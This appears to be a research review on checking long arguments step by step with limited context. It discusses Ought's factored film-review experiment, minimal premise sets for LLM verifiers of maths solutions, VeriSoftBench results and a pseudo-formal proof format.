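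A defender of the tree can answer that ignorance does little harm if workers admit it. Vaniver suggests that a worker could reply, "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me." This takes some of the organiser's time but doesn't endorse anything false. The reply works for "ε-light" but not for the identity of R, because a checker who assumes the textbook definition won't notice a problem. An organiser could ask all checkers to list what they assumed beyond the text they received, which might reveal that they used the textbook definition. Sun's agent had to list its dependencies similarly, though it got no more verdicts right than the sentence-by-sentence method.

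Strong HCH handles this better because the worker assigned to page one can remain available. The organiser can send that worker each later step and ask whether anything in it conflicts with the page. The worker needs to see only the page and the step. Checking 1,000 steps against 50 pages of definitions this way takes 50,000 consultations. The method also misses conflicts that appear only when someone reads two of the pages together, such as a definition and a later amendment to it. Fifty pages make 1,225 pairs, so checking every step against every pair would take more than 1.2 million further consultations. An index of terms would greatly reduce the number, but it would miss dependencies where the step contains no term to look up.

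Checkers also bring their own knowledge. A mathematician who judges a step about rings has years of training, so the tree has to supply only the context specific to the argument. Relying on that training seems to me a good answer for a short proof in an established field.

It is weaker for a proof that builds a new theory over hundreds of pages, where even an expert would have to learn the earlier chapters to understand the later ones.

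Eliezer Yudkowsky develops that difficulty in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagines workers who each live for a single day, know arithmetic at the start and can master algebra by the end. He then asks how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique that uses second derivatives to train neural networks. He chose it because no everyday metaphor would let someone without calculus use it. Ought observes that workers with pointers can carry out any computation, with each worker performing one step of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer). Yudkowsky objects that the workers would then be running a program that none of them understands, so their good judgement would have no influence on what it does.

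Checking a finished derivation is easier than inventing the technique. But the example does show that a token count doesn't measure how much a reader must already know to use a definition. "The Hessian is the matrix of second partial derivatives" takes up very little of a context budget, but a reader who learned algebra this morning still can't use it.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter is to "actually run the experiment", on simpler tasks about which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions. A commenter asked what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that it could roughly go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people had pointers, but he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted that one day was enough to become fluent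 in calculus. Ten such levels, counting the root, would require about 1.1 billion days of work, so any real experiment has to use a far smaller tree.

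## What happened when people judged steps without seeing the rest?

Ought has tested a tree with two levels, though testing one with ten is not feasible. In January 2020 it reported how well people could judge claims about film reviews when each person saw one step of an argument and never saw the review. Ought traced each mistake to a cause, so the individual mistakes are more useful than the averages, which are hard to interpret for reasons given below.

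### The film-review experiment

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert. The expert wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then made the best case they could for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that might undermine each step.

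Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. Depth 2 added a layer of subclaims between the quotations and the root claim, so one step led from the subclaims to the root claim and each of the others led from quotations to a subclaim. A judge saw one step and estimated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how likely its conclusion was given the evidence.

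Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had estimates from at least four people. The root claim was true in 24 of these trees and false in 25. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. People made 2,722 judgments across the three versions.

Ought needed two settings to turn the estimates into a verdict. The first is a percentile, which reduces the estimates for a step to one figure. If four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, which is closer to the sceptics' estimates. The second is a threshold that this figure must exceed for the step to pass. Under the weakest-link rule, one step below the threshold was enough to reject the root claim.

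### Accuracy at each depth

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 (subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

(The first two rows add up to 51 trees, so they seem to include the two that Ought otherwise left out.)

Someone who rejected every claim would score 0.51, so the figure for depth 0 is no better than chance. When Ought asked people to guess from the claim alone, they were right about 20 of the 51. Judges who saw evidence did better. At depth 2 they accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought was willing to reject true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

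The results do not show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. The two differ by about one tree in each column, and Ought claims no significant difference. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could also read up to 400 characters of subclaims, twice the supporting text that anyone saw at depth 1. Later work on debate gives some reason to doubt that a layer of argument adds much to good quotations. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could consult the passage. Quotations from the passage improved their accuracy, but arguments for each answer did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) allowed five minutes and added a second round of argument, but the arguments still did not help.

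A bigger problem with the accuracy figures is that Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping over 80 per cent of accepted claims true. It had no fresh trees to test these settings on. Other settings gave much weaker results at depth 2. Accuracy fell to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, and to 0.55 with the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75 per cent. In both cases, four in ten of the accepted claims were false.

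The best setting at depth 2 is also odd, because it let one very sceptical judge reject a whole tree. It used a threshold of 23 per cent and the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate when each step has seven or eight. If the roughly 32 estimates per tree were independent, and each had just under a 3 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, that would be enough to reject 14 of 24 true claims. The rule also gets stricter as more people judge each step or as the tree grows, so nobody could apply the same percentile and threshold to a longer argument.

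Ought acknowledged further weaknesses. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, which gave them context they weren't supposed to have, although Ought asked about this and excluded the affected judgments. No group of judges read the entire review, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy people lost by seeing only a step.

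### How false claims got through

For its study of individual mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. (An accuracy of 0.59 implies 20 mistakes, not 21, and Ought does not explain the difference.)

One false claim, slightly simplified, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who saw only these words could easily think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which is fairly clear from the rest of the review, where the reviewer mentions, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate.

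Ought describes the pattern with two probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim looks likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely from the whole review. The second expert had read the review and knew this, but could quote only 200 characters to show it. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the correcting details were scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters, and no short extract contained enough of them.

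*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, proposes that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. The rest of Ebert's review clearly would change it, but only someone who has the context can apply this test. The paper also argues that people judge inconsistently whether a claim can stand alone, and describes a case where it became apparent that context was missing only after the fact-check.

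A rebuttal in the expert's own words would have been much shorter. "The activists are adults, and one has a college degree" takes fewer than 60 characters. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals, each with supporting quotations and a rebuttal of its own. That would add steps to the tree, and Ought had not yet tried it.

The brats are the clearest case of distant text changing a verdict, but they are not typical of the false acceptances. Ought listed every cause that contributed substantially to each false acceptance, so a tree can appear in several rows.

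| Cause | False acceptances affected (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| A step was too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |

Seven trees had both of the leading causes, so the counts can't show which mattered more. In one example, about a film banned in China, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Neither subclaim established that the reviewer wanted people to see the politics, and in fact the reviewer wanted them to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges could have noticed this gap from the text in front of them, but most did not.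 The second expert couldn't point it out, because no passage in the review states that the root claim doesn't follow from the subclaims.

More context would not obviously have helped there, but a simpler step or a rebuttal that explained the flaw might have. Missing context could explain at most three of the nine failures, the trees with ambiguous or figurative evidence, and Ought listed other causes for those as well.

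Mathematical definitions should be easier to supply than the activists' age, because an author usually states a definition in one place and an organiser can copy it. An unwritten convention, such as the one about linear groups, is more like the film review.

### Why true claims failed

Scattered evidence also caused false rejections. In six of the twelve, the evidence for a true claim was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. Ought gives the example of a paragraph describing the small cruelties a film's heroine suffers, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her book. The paragraph leaves the reader with a good impression of the film, although hardly any sentence praises it. An expert who can quote only 200 characters can't reproduce that effect.

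Ought expected larger trees to solve this because separate branches could handle separate details. That seems plausible for a list of incidents, but it is less clear that a judge who reads three subclaims about Ruth's bad week would get the same impression as someone who reads the paragraph.

Many of the other false rejections had little to do with context. The experts' mistakes, such as vague claims or overly specific subclaims, contributed substantially to eight of the twelve. In five, the truth of the root claim was debatable.

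### What people assume when they can't see

Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50 per cent, even where the expert had written a false claim. This helps to explain why the best setting relied on the most sceptical judge.

Raters showed a similar tendency in a later experiment that varied the context directly. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked people to rate replies in 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Different raters saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation, and those who saw none rated more replies as relevant. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters gave replies the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against them. A checker who assumes that a ring has an identity makes much the same mistake. Language models can make it too. In *Judges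 Follow the Reference* (2026), model judges preferred a wrong value they could see to a right one whose source was out of view.

Raters also agreed more about relevance when they saw more context. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.53 with no earlier conversation to 0.61 with part of it and 0.70 with all of it. Much of the useful context came early, when people usually said what sort of film they wanted. Raters who saw only that first request gave ratings about as consistent as those of raters who saw the full conversation, and they had far less to read. If the same is true of proofs, a checker may need only the relevant sentence from the beginning of the proof.

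Agreement on usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68 when raters saw some context, then fell to 0.56 when they saw the full conversation. Raters judging usefulness could also see how the user responded to the recommendation, and the longer history seems to have made that response harder to interpret. Agreement is an imperfect measure, since raters can agree on a wrong answer.

### Definitions at the point of use

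If readers need a distant definition, software could show it where the term appears. Head, Lo and colleagues (2020) built a tool that does this, called ScholarPhi, and described it in *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols*. When a reader clicks on a term or symbol, a small box shows its most recent definition before that point in the paper. The reader can also open a list of all the definitions the tool has for that term or symbol.

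The researchers first watched nine people read. Eight were confused by a term, and many put off looking it up in the hope that the text would explain it later. Readers evidently don't always look something up when they can, which also matters for schemes that give checkers references to open.

In the main test, 27 researchers answered three questions about a machine-learning paper, with four minutes for each. They answered one with ScholarPhi, one with an ordinary PDF reader, and one with a reader that faded out every sentence without the selected term. With ScholarPhi they took about 45 seconds less than with the PDF reader and looked at 25 percentage points less of the paper. They were also more confident, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale, but no more likely to be right.

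One question, for which readers had to give every meaning of the symbol T, accounts for much of that disappointing result. The paper uses T for the length of a vector, in the name of a neural network layer, and for the transpose of a matrix. It doesn't define all of these, so ScholarPhi's list was incomplete. Nine people answered this question with ScholarPhi, and almost all got it wrong because they assumed the list was complete. On the other two questions, readers did better with the tool than without it.

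This finding is awkward for anyone who wants to attach definitions to steps, because a checker may see less need to search the paper with an incomplete list than with no list. Head and colleagues had also extracted the definitions by hand, so the list in this test was unusually good. An automatic system they tried on the same paper found only 6 per cent of the definitions. Newer language models can probably do better.

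ScholarPhi also put a glossary at the front of the paper, but it was the least popular feature. During 15 to 20 minutes of free reading, only six of the 27 participants spent ten seconds or more on it, while nearly everyone opened definitions in the text. This slightly favors putting definitions beside the step, at least for human checkers. But the test covered only one paper and asked people to find information, not to judge whether an inference was valid.

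Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, came closer to testing how well people check solutions. They asked 125 people to find mistakes in solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long. People detected 73.5 per cent of the errors with plain text. They detected between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent, and worked slightly faster, with three interactive layouts that kept the problem and a summary of its quantities beside the solution. The layouts also added colors and new ways to display or move through the steps, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the summary. Only 50 of the 500 solutions in the collection were correct, so the study provides little evidence about how often people reject correct ones.

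Somebody still has to decide which earlier statements belong beside a step. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested people on a related task. Eighty people read reasoning written by a language model and chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would have made the model write a different later one. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But a sentence can affect what the model writes later without being a premise for it. In one example, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." It is supported by the statement that gives the length of a sprint, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well people can pick out the premises of a step.

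### Judging a book in parts

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest early attempt to have people judge parts of a text without having read the whole. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model that could process only 2,048 tokens at once, to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarised every section, then summarised the summaries in groups until only one was left. People compared and rated the summaries at each level, and OpenAI used their preferences to train the model.

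The method saved a lot of time. A person took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took.

Raters had instructions to compare each summary only with the text that the model had received. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model received only a section that doesn't, and it wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater who saw only that section would have had little reason to object. One level up, raters compared the model's summary with the summaries from the level below, so they would have had to treat the marriage proposal as a fact.

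The model had some context, because it received each section along with as many summaries of earlier sections as would fit. But a summary leaves out whatever looks unimportant at the time. Wu and colleagues point out that a detail in a mystery novel may matter only many chapters later, and that resentment between two characters may build through hints too slight for any chapter summary to include.

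For the final test, two people read each of 40 new books in full and rated the summaries. The scores were significantly lower than those for any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The comparison is loose, since summarising a whole book is also harder than summarising a page. Raters also agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Letting them consult the original text might have helped, but Wu and colleagues did not do this because of GPT-3's small context window and the extra work for the raters. Current models can read far more, so the first reason largely no longer applies.

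Giving raters the relevant extracts instead of the whole book is difficult. In *FABLES* (2024), annotators checked claims in summaries of books and quoted evidence for their verdicts. The evidence covered every part of their reasoning only 51.6 per cent of the time. *FABLES* reports that collecting enough evidence to judge each claim from the extracts alone would have been much more difficult and sometimes impossible.

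## How much context does a model need to check one step?

The annotators who collected evidence for *FABLES* often left out part of what a reader would need. An organiser who prepares extracts for model checkers has the same task at every step. If the extract lacks a premise, even an excellent checker can't judge the step properly. But a checker that has everything it needs may still reach the wrong verdict if the extract also contains a lot of text that the step doesn't use.

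### The minimal premise set

An ideal extract contains a minimal premise set, which means a set of earlier statements that is enough to judge the step and has nothing in it to spare. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, give a formal definition. For a problem q, a set S of earlier statements and a conclusion C, write q; S ⊢ C if C follows from the problem and the statements in S. Then S is minimal if

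q; S ⊢ C, but q; S′ ⊬ C for every smaller set S′ contained in S.

A step can have more than one minimal premise set. Suppose an argument has established that n is divisible by 12, that n is even and that n is divisible by 3, and now concludes that n is divisible by 6. The first statement is enough on its own. The second and third are also enough together, but neither is enough alone. An organiser can therefore use any complete set to show that a valid step is valid, without knowing which statements the author had in mind.

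Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, define the set in terms of a reader instead. They use a function F that estimates whether someone could verify a step s from a set of premises P, and require that

F(s | P) = 1, but F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

The difference matters because if C follows from S, it still follows after ten pages are added to S, but the extra pages may cause a reader who judged the step correctly from S to get it wrong. The second definition also makes the set depend on the reader. A reader who doesn't know that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6 needs that rule as a further premise.

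Extracts are harder to prepare for invalid steps, because no set of true premises makes those steps follow. Whoever writes the extract has to guess what the author was relying on. If the checker then rejects the step, the organiser can't tell from the verdict alone whether the author made a mistake or the extract was incomplete.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

The first measurements are mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. When Ling and colleagues had it judge whole solutions at once, it approved 97 per cent of the correct ones and 93 per cent of the faulty ones. Half of the solutions were correct, so its accuracy was 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

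They then had it judge one step at a time, given either all the premises available at that point or only the minimal set. They used 50 correct and 50 faulty items from each of six collections of problems, mostly arithmetic and algebra. In some runs, the prompt also included a worked example of how to check a step.

| Premises shown | Worked example | Correct items accepted | Faulty items rejected | Accuracy |
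|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Minimal | No | 75% | 31% | 53% |
| Minimal | Yes | 85% | 54% | 69% |

With the worked example, cutting the premises to the minimum raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and reduced both kinds of mistake. With minimal premises, adding the example raised accuracy by 16 points. GPT-3.5 did no better with minimal premises and no example than with all the premises and an example. Ling and colleagues did not test all the premises without an example, so their results don't show whether the two improvements are independent.

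Surplus text could also make the model too strict. On questions about dates, it accepted only 26 per cent of the correct items when it saw every premise, but 90 per cent when it saw only the minimal set. On multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose only from 61 to 67 per cent with the minimal set, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 items.

Shorter premise lists made no difference on the Last Letters task, which asks for the last letters of several words, joined in order, so "river stone lamp" gives "rep". GPT-3.5 scored 51 per cent with either list. Ling and colleagues suggest that each step in this task depends on all the earlier ones, which leaves little to remove. That may be right, but GPT-3.5 may also have been bad at spelling, since language models read text in chunks of several letters. It does not seem to have been judging the steps at all, because it accepted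 nearly everything when given the worked example, and without the example it rejected 88 per cent of the correct items and 80 per cent of the faulty ones.

Repeated votes helped mostly with valid steps. On one collection of simple arithmetic problems, taking ten votes on each step instead of one raised the score on correct items from 86 to 92 per cent, but raised the score on faulty items only from 38 to 40 per cent. The model was making the same mistake about the faulty steps each time.

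### Finding the premises first

In Ling and colleagues' method, the model that writes the solution must also number and cite its premises. Mukherjee and colleagues start from an ordinary solution. First, a model reads the solution up to a given step and lists the earlier steps that serve as its premises. Then a model judges the step, checking its arithmetic in isolation and its logic against the listed premises.

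Recall and precision measure the quality of such a list. Recall is the share of the actual premises that the model listed, and precision is the share of the listed premises that are actual premises. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about recall, because a checker can ignore extra premises but needs all the actual ones.

| Model | Recall across four collections of problems | Precision |
|---|---|---|
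| Llama 3.1 70B | 96–98% | 70–81% |
| GPT-4o | 90–94% | 69–86% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 89–95% | 73–84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80–89% | 51–66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60–73% | 56–67% |

Checking a step requires all of its premises, so even these high recall figures leave some steps incomplete. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o found 94.4 per cent of the premises. If it missed premises independently, it would find both premises of a two-premise step about 89 per cent of the time, and all the premises of a five-premise step about 75 per cent of the time. At one and a half premises per step, it would miss eight or nine premises in a 100-step argument.

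Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking separately whether each earlier step was a premise of the current one. GPT-4o's recall rose from 94 to 99 per cent on correct solutions but fell on faulty ones, and its precision fell on both. The model tended to include indirect dependencies, such as a premise of a premise. The number of questions also grows with the square of the solution's length, so 3,000 steps would require about 4.5 million questions.

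The two-stage method does not really solve the context budget problem, because the model that finds a step's premises reads everything before that step, even though the model that judges the step reads very little. This works for a solution of seven steps. In a proof of 200 pages, finding the premises becomes a long-context task, and the model might miss a premise as distant as a definition on page one. Block verification, which Barkallah and colleagues use, moves that work to an earlier stage, where a model rewrites the proof.

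### What the gain in accuracy consists of

On GSM8K, GPT-4o classified 79.8 per cent of steps correctly when it saw only the premises it had found, compared with 68.5 per cent when it saw the whole solution so far. Part of this gain has little to do with shorter context. Mukherjee and colleagues class each step as correct, wrong in itself, or valid but based on an earlier mistake. The model had to recognise the last kind itself when it saw the whole solution so far, but a program found those steps in the premises-only setup by following the links from each step to its premises.

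| Kind of step | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Wrong in itself | 48.2% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Valid, but based on a mistake | 13.2% | 44.9% | 12.0% | 57.5% |

A checker that judges only the inference should pass the steps in the last row, so the middle row better shows how a short context affects the checker's own judgement. The gain in that row is still worthwhile, at 7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama.

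Benchmarks differ in how they treat the last kind of step, so their scores are hard to compare. For example, *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a collection of difficult mathematical solutions with a verdict on every step. Its prompt, as reproduced by Barkallah and colleagues, shows the model the entire solution and tells it to mark any step based on an earlier error as incorrect. A checker that saw only the premises would judge those steps properly but be scored as wrong. *Hard2Verify* also reports that weaker models mark nearly every step correct, much as GPT-3.5 did two years earlier.

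Mukherjee and colleagues tested seven models on four collections. In 27 of the 28 combinations, the models passed fewer of the steps in entirely correct solutions when they saw only the premises. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the share it passed rose from 98.3 to 99.8 per cent. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, its share fell from 98.6 to 91.8 per cent.

If every step has to pass and the verdicts are independent, a correct seven-step solution would pass about 90 per cent of the time at the first rate and 55 per cent at the second. The second figure is probably too low, because the program also rejects every later step that relies on a wrongly rejected one, so rejections tend to cluster.

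Shortening the context hurt the smallest Llama model more than it helped. Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on MATH fell from 60.2 to 54.9 per cent, and it passed only 51 per cent of the steps in correct solutions, down from 91. It still passed only 52 per cent of those steps when given the reference premise lists, so incomplete lists were not the main cause. Given the whole solution, the model approved most steps. The shorter context made it reject more steps but did not make it much better at telling good steps from bad ones.

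Better premise lists would not have helped larger models much either. GPT-4o scored 76.5 per cent on MATH with its own lists and 76.8 per cent with the reference lists, although the difference reached 3.5 points on another collection. In problems this short, most of the remaining mistakes came from judging the step rather than finding its premises.

All of these scores measure agreement with OpenAI's o1-preview, which produced the reference premises and verdicts for the 607 solutions. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with o1-preview's premises in 4 and with its verdicts in 5. With error rates of 6 or 7 per cent, a gain of 11 points is still credible, but differences of two or three points are hard to trust. GPT-4o had planted the errors in 190 of the solutions, and models detected planted errors more easily than natural ones.

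### A checker that assumes nothing

A more extreme system makes the extra false rejections easier to understand. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to find each step's premises with Mukherjee and colleagues' method. A model then translated the step and its premises into logical formulas, and Z3, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, checked the step. A separate tool searched the web for evidence about factual claims.

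Z3 can't apply common sense, so any small gap or unstated assumption leads to a rejection. The system found 80 per cent of the errors in 13 long pieces of model reasoning, which contained 2,030 sentences. GPT-5 found 66 per cent when simply asked whether each sentence was wrong. But only 31 per cent of the sentences the system flagged were wrong, compared with 43 per cent of those flagged with the simple prompt.

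These false alarms have other causes besides short premise lists. The fact-checking tool counted a claim as an error whenever it found no sources or its sources conflicted, and translating the text into formulas can introduce mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a person reviews every flagged sentence, and reviewing a short list is less work than searching the whole text. But in a tree where one failed step rejects the whole argument, these false alarms would let hardly any long argument pass.

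A minimal premise set for Z3 would have to include statements so obvious that no author would write them down.

### How many premises, and how far back?

Small extracts are possible only if steps have few premises, which is true on average. The solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues collected averaged 7.3 steps and 11.3 references to premises, or about 1.5 per step. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found similar numbers in much longer texts. They analysed 1,260 traces (the working that models write out before they answer) on mathematics, science and debating topics. Average trace length ranged from 29 to 456 steps, depending on the model and the task, but the average number of links leading into a step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0.

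This is encouraging for context locality, because a trace more than ten times as long did not have more links per step. However, the figure is only a rough count of premises, because some links connect a plan to the step that carries it out, or a claim to a later remark that casts doubt on it. A model also drew most of the links. On traces that people annotated by hand, it scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the score counts a correct link with the wrong label as a mistake.

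People can draw such links consistently if they have clear instructions. Two researchers independently labeled each hand-annotated trace, and their agreement about which steps were connected, and how, was 0.92 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Levy and colleagues' readers did little better than guessing, but they were answering a different question and had much less preparation.

The average can also be low even when a few steps need more context than any reasonable budget allows. For example, the last step of a proof by cases uses the result of every case, so a proof with twelve cases has at least one step with twelve premises.

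The number of premises doesn't determine how far back they appear, either. In a logic puzzle from *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), Fiona is green. Under the puzzle's rules, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. The first and fourth inferences both use the fact that Fiona is green. A checker who received only the last two statements before the fourth inference would know that Fiona is smart and red, but not that she is green.

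In a long trace, a step may depend on a definition given hundreds of steps earlier. Models sometimes repeat an earlier fact shortly before they use it. Lee and colleagues put these repetitions in a separate category. When a model repeats a fact this way, a checker can judge the step that uses it from a small extract that includes the copy. But this relies on the copy being accurate, so somebody has to compare it with the original.

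### Surplus text in large software projects

The experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o used short problems and old models, so they are weak evidence about current models, which can take a whole book as input. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much longer inputs. The models had to write proofs instead of checking them, but the study separates the effects of surplus text from those of missing premises unusually well.

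*VeriSoftBench* consists of 500 theorems from 23 software projects, all written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Most are about the correctness of programs, and they use terms that each project defines for itself, often several files away. Even a model trained on a lot of mathematics can't infer what these terms mean without their definitions.

Each model tried every theorem under two conditions. In the curated condition, it saw the relevant part of the theorem's own file, the definitions and lemmas from other files that a known proof uses directly, and every definition that these rely on in turn. Xin and colleagues took this list from the known proof but removed the proofs. In the other condition, the model saw all the definitions and lemmas in the project. If a project was too long for the model, Xin and colleagues put the curated items first and filled the remaining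 space with other material, so the model had the text it needed in both conditions.

In 21 of the projects, the curated text averaged about 5,400 tokens and the whole project about 45,000. In the other two, the curated text averaged about 6,300 tokens and the whole project about 2.9 million. Models had eight attempts at each theorem, and the three general-purpose models could also revise each failed attempt up to three times.

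| Model | Theorems proved with curated text | Theorems proved with the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

All four models did worse with the whole project. The two strongest dropped by 31 and 40 theorems, and the other two by only nine and two, which could easily be chance. An appendix gives slightly different totals for Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4 and 35.8 per cent, so the size of its loss is somewhat uncertain.

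The loss was larger where there was more surplus text. In the 21 smaller projects, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 47.6 to 43.7 per cent, a loss of about a twelfth of its successes. In the two largest, it fell from 17.6 to 10.9 per cent, a loss of more than a third. Those two projects are also harder for other reasons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The damage was still modest, given that the smaller projects supplied about eight times as much text as the curated extracts. This may be partly because surplus text sometimes helps. For example, one theorem concerns 32-bit numbers, and the whole project includes a closely related result about 64-bit numbers. The known proof doesn't use that result, but a model can use it as a pattern. This probably helps with finding a proof more than with checking one, since a checker doesn't need ideas. Surplus text may therefore harm checking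 more than these figures suggest, but checking is also usually easier than proving, so the harm may be smaller.

Even with the curated text, the best model failed on 59 per cent of the theorems. In about half of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, under both conditions, the first error was a reference to a definition or lemma that Lean couldn't find. The model often had the right names in its context but wrote others, so supplying a definition doesn't guarantee that the checker will use it.

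Xin and colleagues found that the best predictor of failure was the length of the longest chain of definitions, in which one definition uses a second, the second uses a third, and so on. Chain length had a correlation of −0.36 with success, and a weaker but still clear correlation of −0.21 among theorems from the same project. The average proof directly used about 12 items from elsewhere in the project, or about 38 counting everything those items relied on, but the number of direct items was only weakly related to failure. About half of the theorems had chains of five or more, and one in ten had chains longer than twelve. An extract of 5,000 tokens can therefore be complete and fit easily within the budget but still be hard to use, because the reader has to work through a dozen definitions to find out what one word in the step means.

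## How can an argument be rewritten so that each part states what it relies on?

An argument can be rewritten once, before anyone checks it, as a set of small units that each list their own assumptions. If an organiser instead leaves the argument as written and prepares an extract for each step, they have to work out again for every step what it relies on. Proofs in formal languages such as Lean already have this form of small units with listed assumptions, but translating research mathematics into Lean can take experts months or years. Barkallah and colleagues try to get the same benefit in ordinary mathematical prose with a format they call Pseudo-Formalization.

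### Modules, citations and inherited assumptions

A pseudo-formal proof consists of modules, each written (P, c, π). P lists the premises, c is the conclusion and π is the proof of c, all in ordinary language. The premises are the assumptions and definitions that apply, and results from other modules are cited separately.

Two structures connect the modules. The first is a citation graph, with an arrow from one module to another if the proof of the first uses the conclusion of the second. This graph must be acyclic. The second is a forest (one or more trees) that records how modules inherit scope. Each module may use the premises of all its ancestors in the forest. It has at most one parent, because a module with two parents could inherit conflicting premises.

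For example, a proof that the square of a whole number n leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4 can be split into three modules. The main module has the premise "n is a whole number". Module A adds the premise "n is even" and concludes that n² is divisible by 4. Module B adds "n is odd" and concludes that n² leaves a remainder of 1. A and B inherit the main module's premise, and the main module cites both.

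A checker who judges B sees that n is a whole number and odd, but not that it is even, because A and B don't inherit from each other. If the proof of B cited A, the checker would also see A's premise, "n is even", and could reject the citation.

### From ordinary prose to a verdict

Few proofs come in this form, so a language model has to rewrite them. For competition problems, Barkallah and colleagues allowed the model three levels: the theorem, propositions below it and lemmas below those. A lemma can inherit the setting of its proposition, but the model must restate any assumption that a reader would otherwise have to trace back through several earlier statements. When a module changes an inherited assumption, the model must write out the full updated list of assumptions and point out the differences.

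The model must also leave the author's mistakes in place. If it repaired a faulty argument, the checkers would approve a proof that the author never wrote. Another call therefore compares each module with the original to find claims that have become stronger or weaker, arguments that have been added or dropped, and assumptions that have moved. The model gets three attempts, and checking goes ahead even if the last one still has discrepancies.

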